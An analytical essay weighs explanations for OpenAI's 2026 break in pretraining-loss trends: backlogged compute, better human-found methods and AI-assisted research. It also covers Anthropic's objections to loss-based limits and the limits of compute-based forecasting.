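The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research and then scaled up in a few quick steps on chips it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation for the break and thinks METR should have included it among its explanations. The break coincides with Spud, a model from around March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people already believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. gw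 estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which is enough time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that those take three to four months.

The timing fits well, and the account doesn't require an unusual speed-up in research. But extra compute is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The METR slope implies that loss fell by about 0.12 to 0.13 between February and the end of November. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has less than 0.1 nats of reducible loss left, so no amount of compute would lower its loss that far. The comparison is loose because the formula describes general text from 2022 and OpenAI tests on code. It still suggests that better data or methods contributed, as gw also assumes.

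AI-assisted research is also plausible. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and OpenAI has similar tools. AI may be especially useful for improving pretraining data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past data improvements look like something automated researchers could find simply by training models on different data and comparing the results.

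But the effect is too small to explain a sevenfold increase. Cotra estimates that methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Three times OpenAI's old rate would be 0.066 a year, well short of 0.156. AI help might explain part of the change, or most of it if the baseline is the four-year average instead of the flat period.

The acceleration of 2024 came with reasoning models, before AI wrote most of anyone's code, which is another reason not to credit AI too quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of its indexes, which was based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL had not focused on.

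*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, makes a related argument about Anthropic. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice, so Anthropic's acceleration may simply be large-scale RL arriving later than at OpenAI. This argument concerns benchmark scores, not pretraining loss, but it is a reason not to attribute every jump to whatever is new at the time.

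### What would separate them

The explanations predict different things:

| Evidence | Repairs and postponed compute | Better methods found by people | AI-assisted research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute per model | jumps around February 2026 | need not jump | need not jump |
| When researchers had the ideas | largely 2024 and 2025 | mostly just before the break | mostly since agents became useful |
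| Loss at other companies | no break unless they had stalled too | a break where the methods are known | a break wherever good agents are in use |
| OpenAI's loss in 2027 | slows once the backlog is gone | depends on new ideas | keeps falling fast, or faster |

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the training compute of each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the new models lie on the old models' curve, compute explains the fall, and if they lie far below it, OpenAI has better methods or data. Training two small models with the same compute, one using the 2025 recipe and the other the 2026 recipe, would test this more directly.

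Separating human from AI contributions is harder, because a single improvement may involve both. Researchers could record who proposed each change, who wrote it and who chose to test it. METR's *Notes* lists an April 2026 study that did something like this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A company's internal records would be much more informative.

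Moving from 0.76 to OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take five to six months at the rate since February, 12 to 17 months at the four-year average, and about three years at the old rate. Reaching that range quickly would be evidence against the idea that OpenAI is only working through a backlog, but it would not prove that AI did the research, since a much larger run could also get there. OpenAI says that another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

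The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies test on different data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable, but the difference in the shape of their trends still supports gw. If AI assistance were the main cause, Anthropic's trend should show a break at least as sharp as OpenAI's, since METR finds that Anthropic's research has sped up so much. OpenAI's larger break probably reflects its earlier stall. Better methods, and perhaps AI help, probably explain the smaller change that both companies share.

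If so, OpenAI's pretraining before 2026 was held back by the lack of a recipe that made large runs worthwhile again, not by a lack of money. The company had bought the chips and had shown with GPT-4.5 that it could finish a large run. Brockman's description suggests that research supplied the recipe, but OpenAI has not said what it repaired. If the repairs were mostly bug fixes and known techniques, engineering deserves more of the credit.

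### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan answered Pachocki's article on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he disagrees with Pachocki's proposal that companies use it to agree on limits. Loss does not measure what RL adds, so a limit on loss would give companies a reason to do more RL.

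*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL, so a forecaster who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed almost all of it. If these are scores on Epoch AI's index, where the frontier has risen by 16.6 points a year, the gap is worth about 16 months of progress. OpenAI released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o.

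Ivanov's estimate from open-weight models, that roughly half of progress happens at a fixed loss, supports the same conclusion. The estimate may not apply to closed models, or to a world where a limit on loss led every company to concentrate on progress that doesn't require lowering it.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which matters even more to someone planning a run of 10^27. Kaplan says outside estimates of these models' compute have typically been too high. At October 2026 H100 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million, roughly 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. The company could have paid for larger final runs if it had preferred them to its other uses of the same chips.

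If algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains, as Kaplan holds, Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 would have failed without better methods. A company with the same chips and the methods of 2023 could not have trained them with less than 10^26 FLOP, however well it ran its cluster. Money mattered mainly because it paid for the research behind those methods, which still depends heavily on compute, so the models are not cheap to reproduce.

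### Forecasts that count tenfold steps

Raw training compute was a very poor guide to progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many forecasts treat each tenfold increase as one unit of progress. By that measure, a Claude model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP is about two thirds of a unit above GPT-4. By Whitfill and colleagues' slope, that increase would only double the length of task a model can handle. GPT-5 handled tasks 25 times longer than GPT-4 could, and it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

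Forecasters can try to keep the tenfold step as a unit by counting effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods improve 3.5- to sixfold a year, a company that never enlarges its runs still takes between a half and four fifths of an effective tenfold step each year. But researchers usually infer the gain in efficiency from the progress that compute doesn't explain. Effective compute therefore fits the past well almost by construction, while a forecast still depends on whether methods keep improving at the same rate. Effective compute also assumes that a method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale.

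Some of the recent progress may not repeat. A comment under the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the length of tasks models could complete grew unusually fast because RL compute was catching up with pretraining compute, and had nearly caught up for Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5. If the extra growth ended there, it would have been a one-time gain that moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Further increases in RL now cost about as much as increases in pretraining. For a company whose RL compute has caught up, a tenfold increase in total compute may again become a more useful unit than it was from 2023 to 2025.

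For planning, the example company needs at least two figures, one for the compute of its next final run and one for the compute it uses to find better methods. More compute for finding methods can produce better models even if final runs stay at 10^26 FLOP, as they mostly have at Anthropic. The reverse is also possible if a company saves up improvements and applies them all to a much larger run, which is roughly what gw thinks OpenAI did. Anthropic may be about to try the same. If Nesov's guess of 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP is right, the pretraining run it has put off until January 2027 will use at least 15 times as much compute as most of the models it released in 2026.
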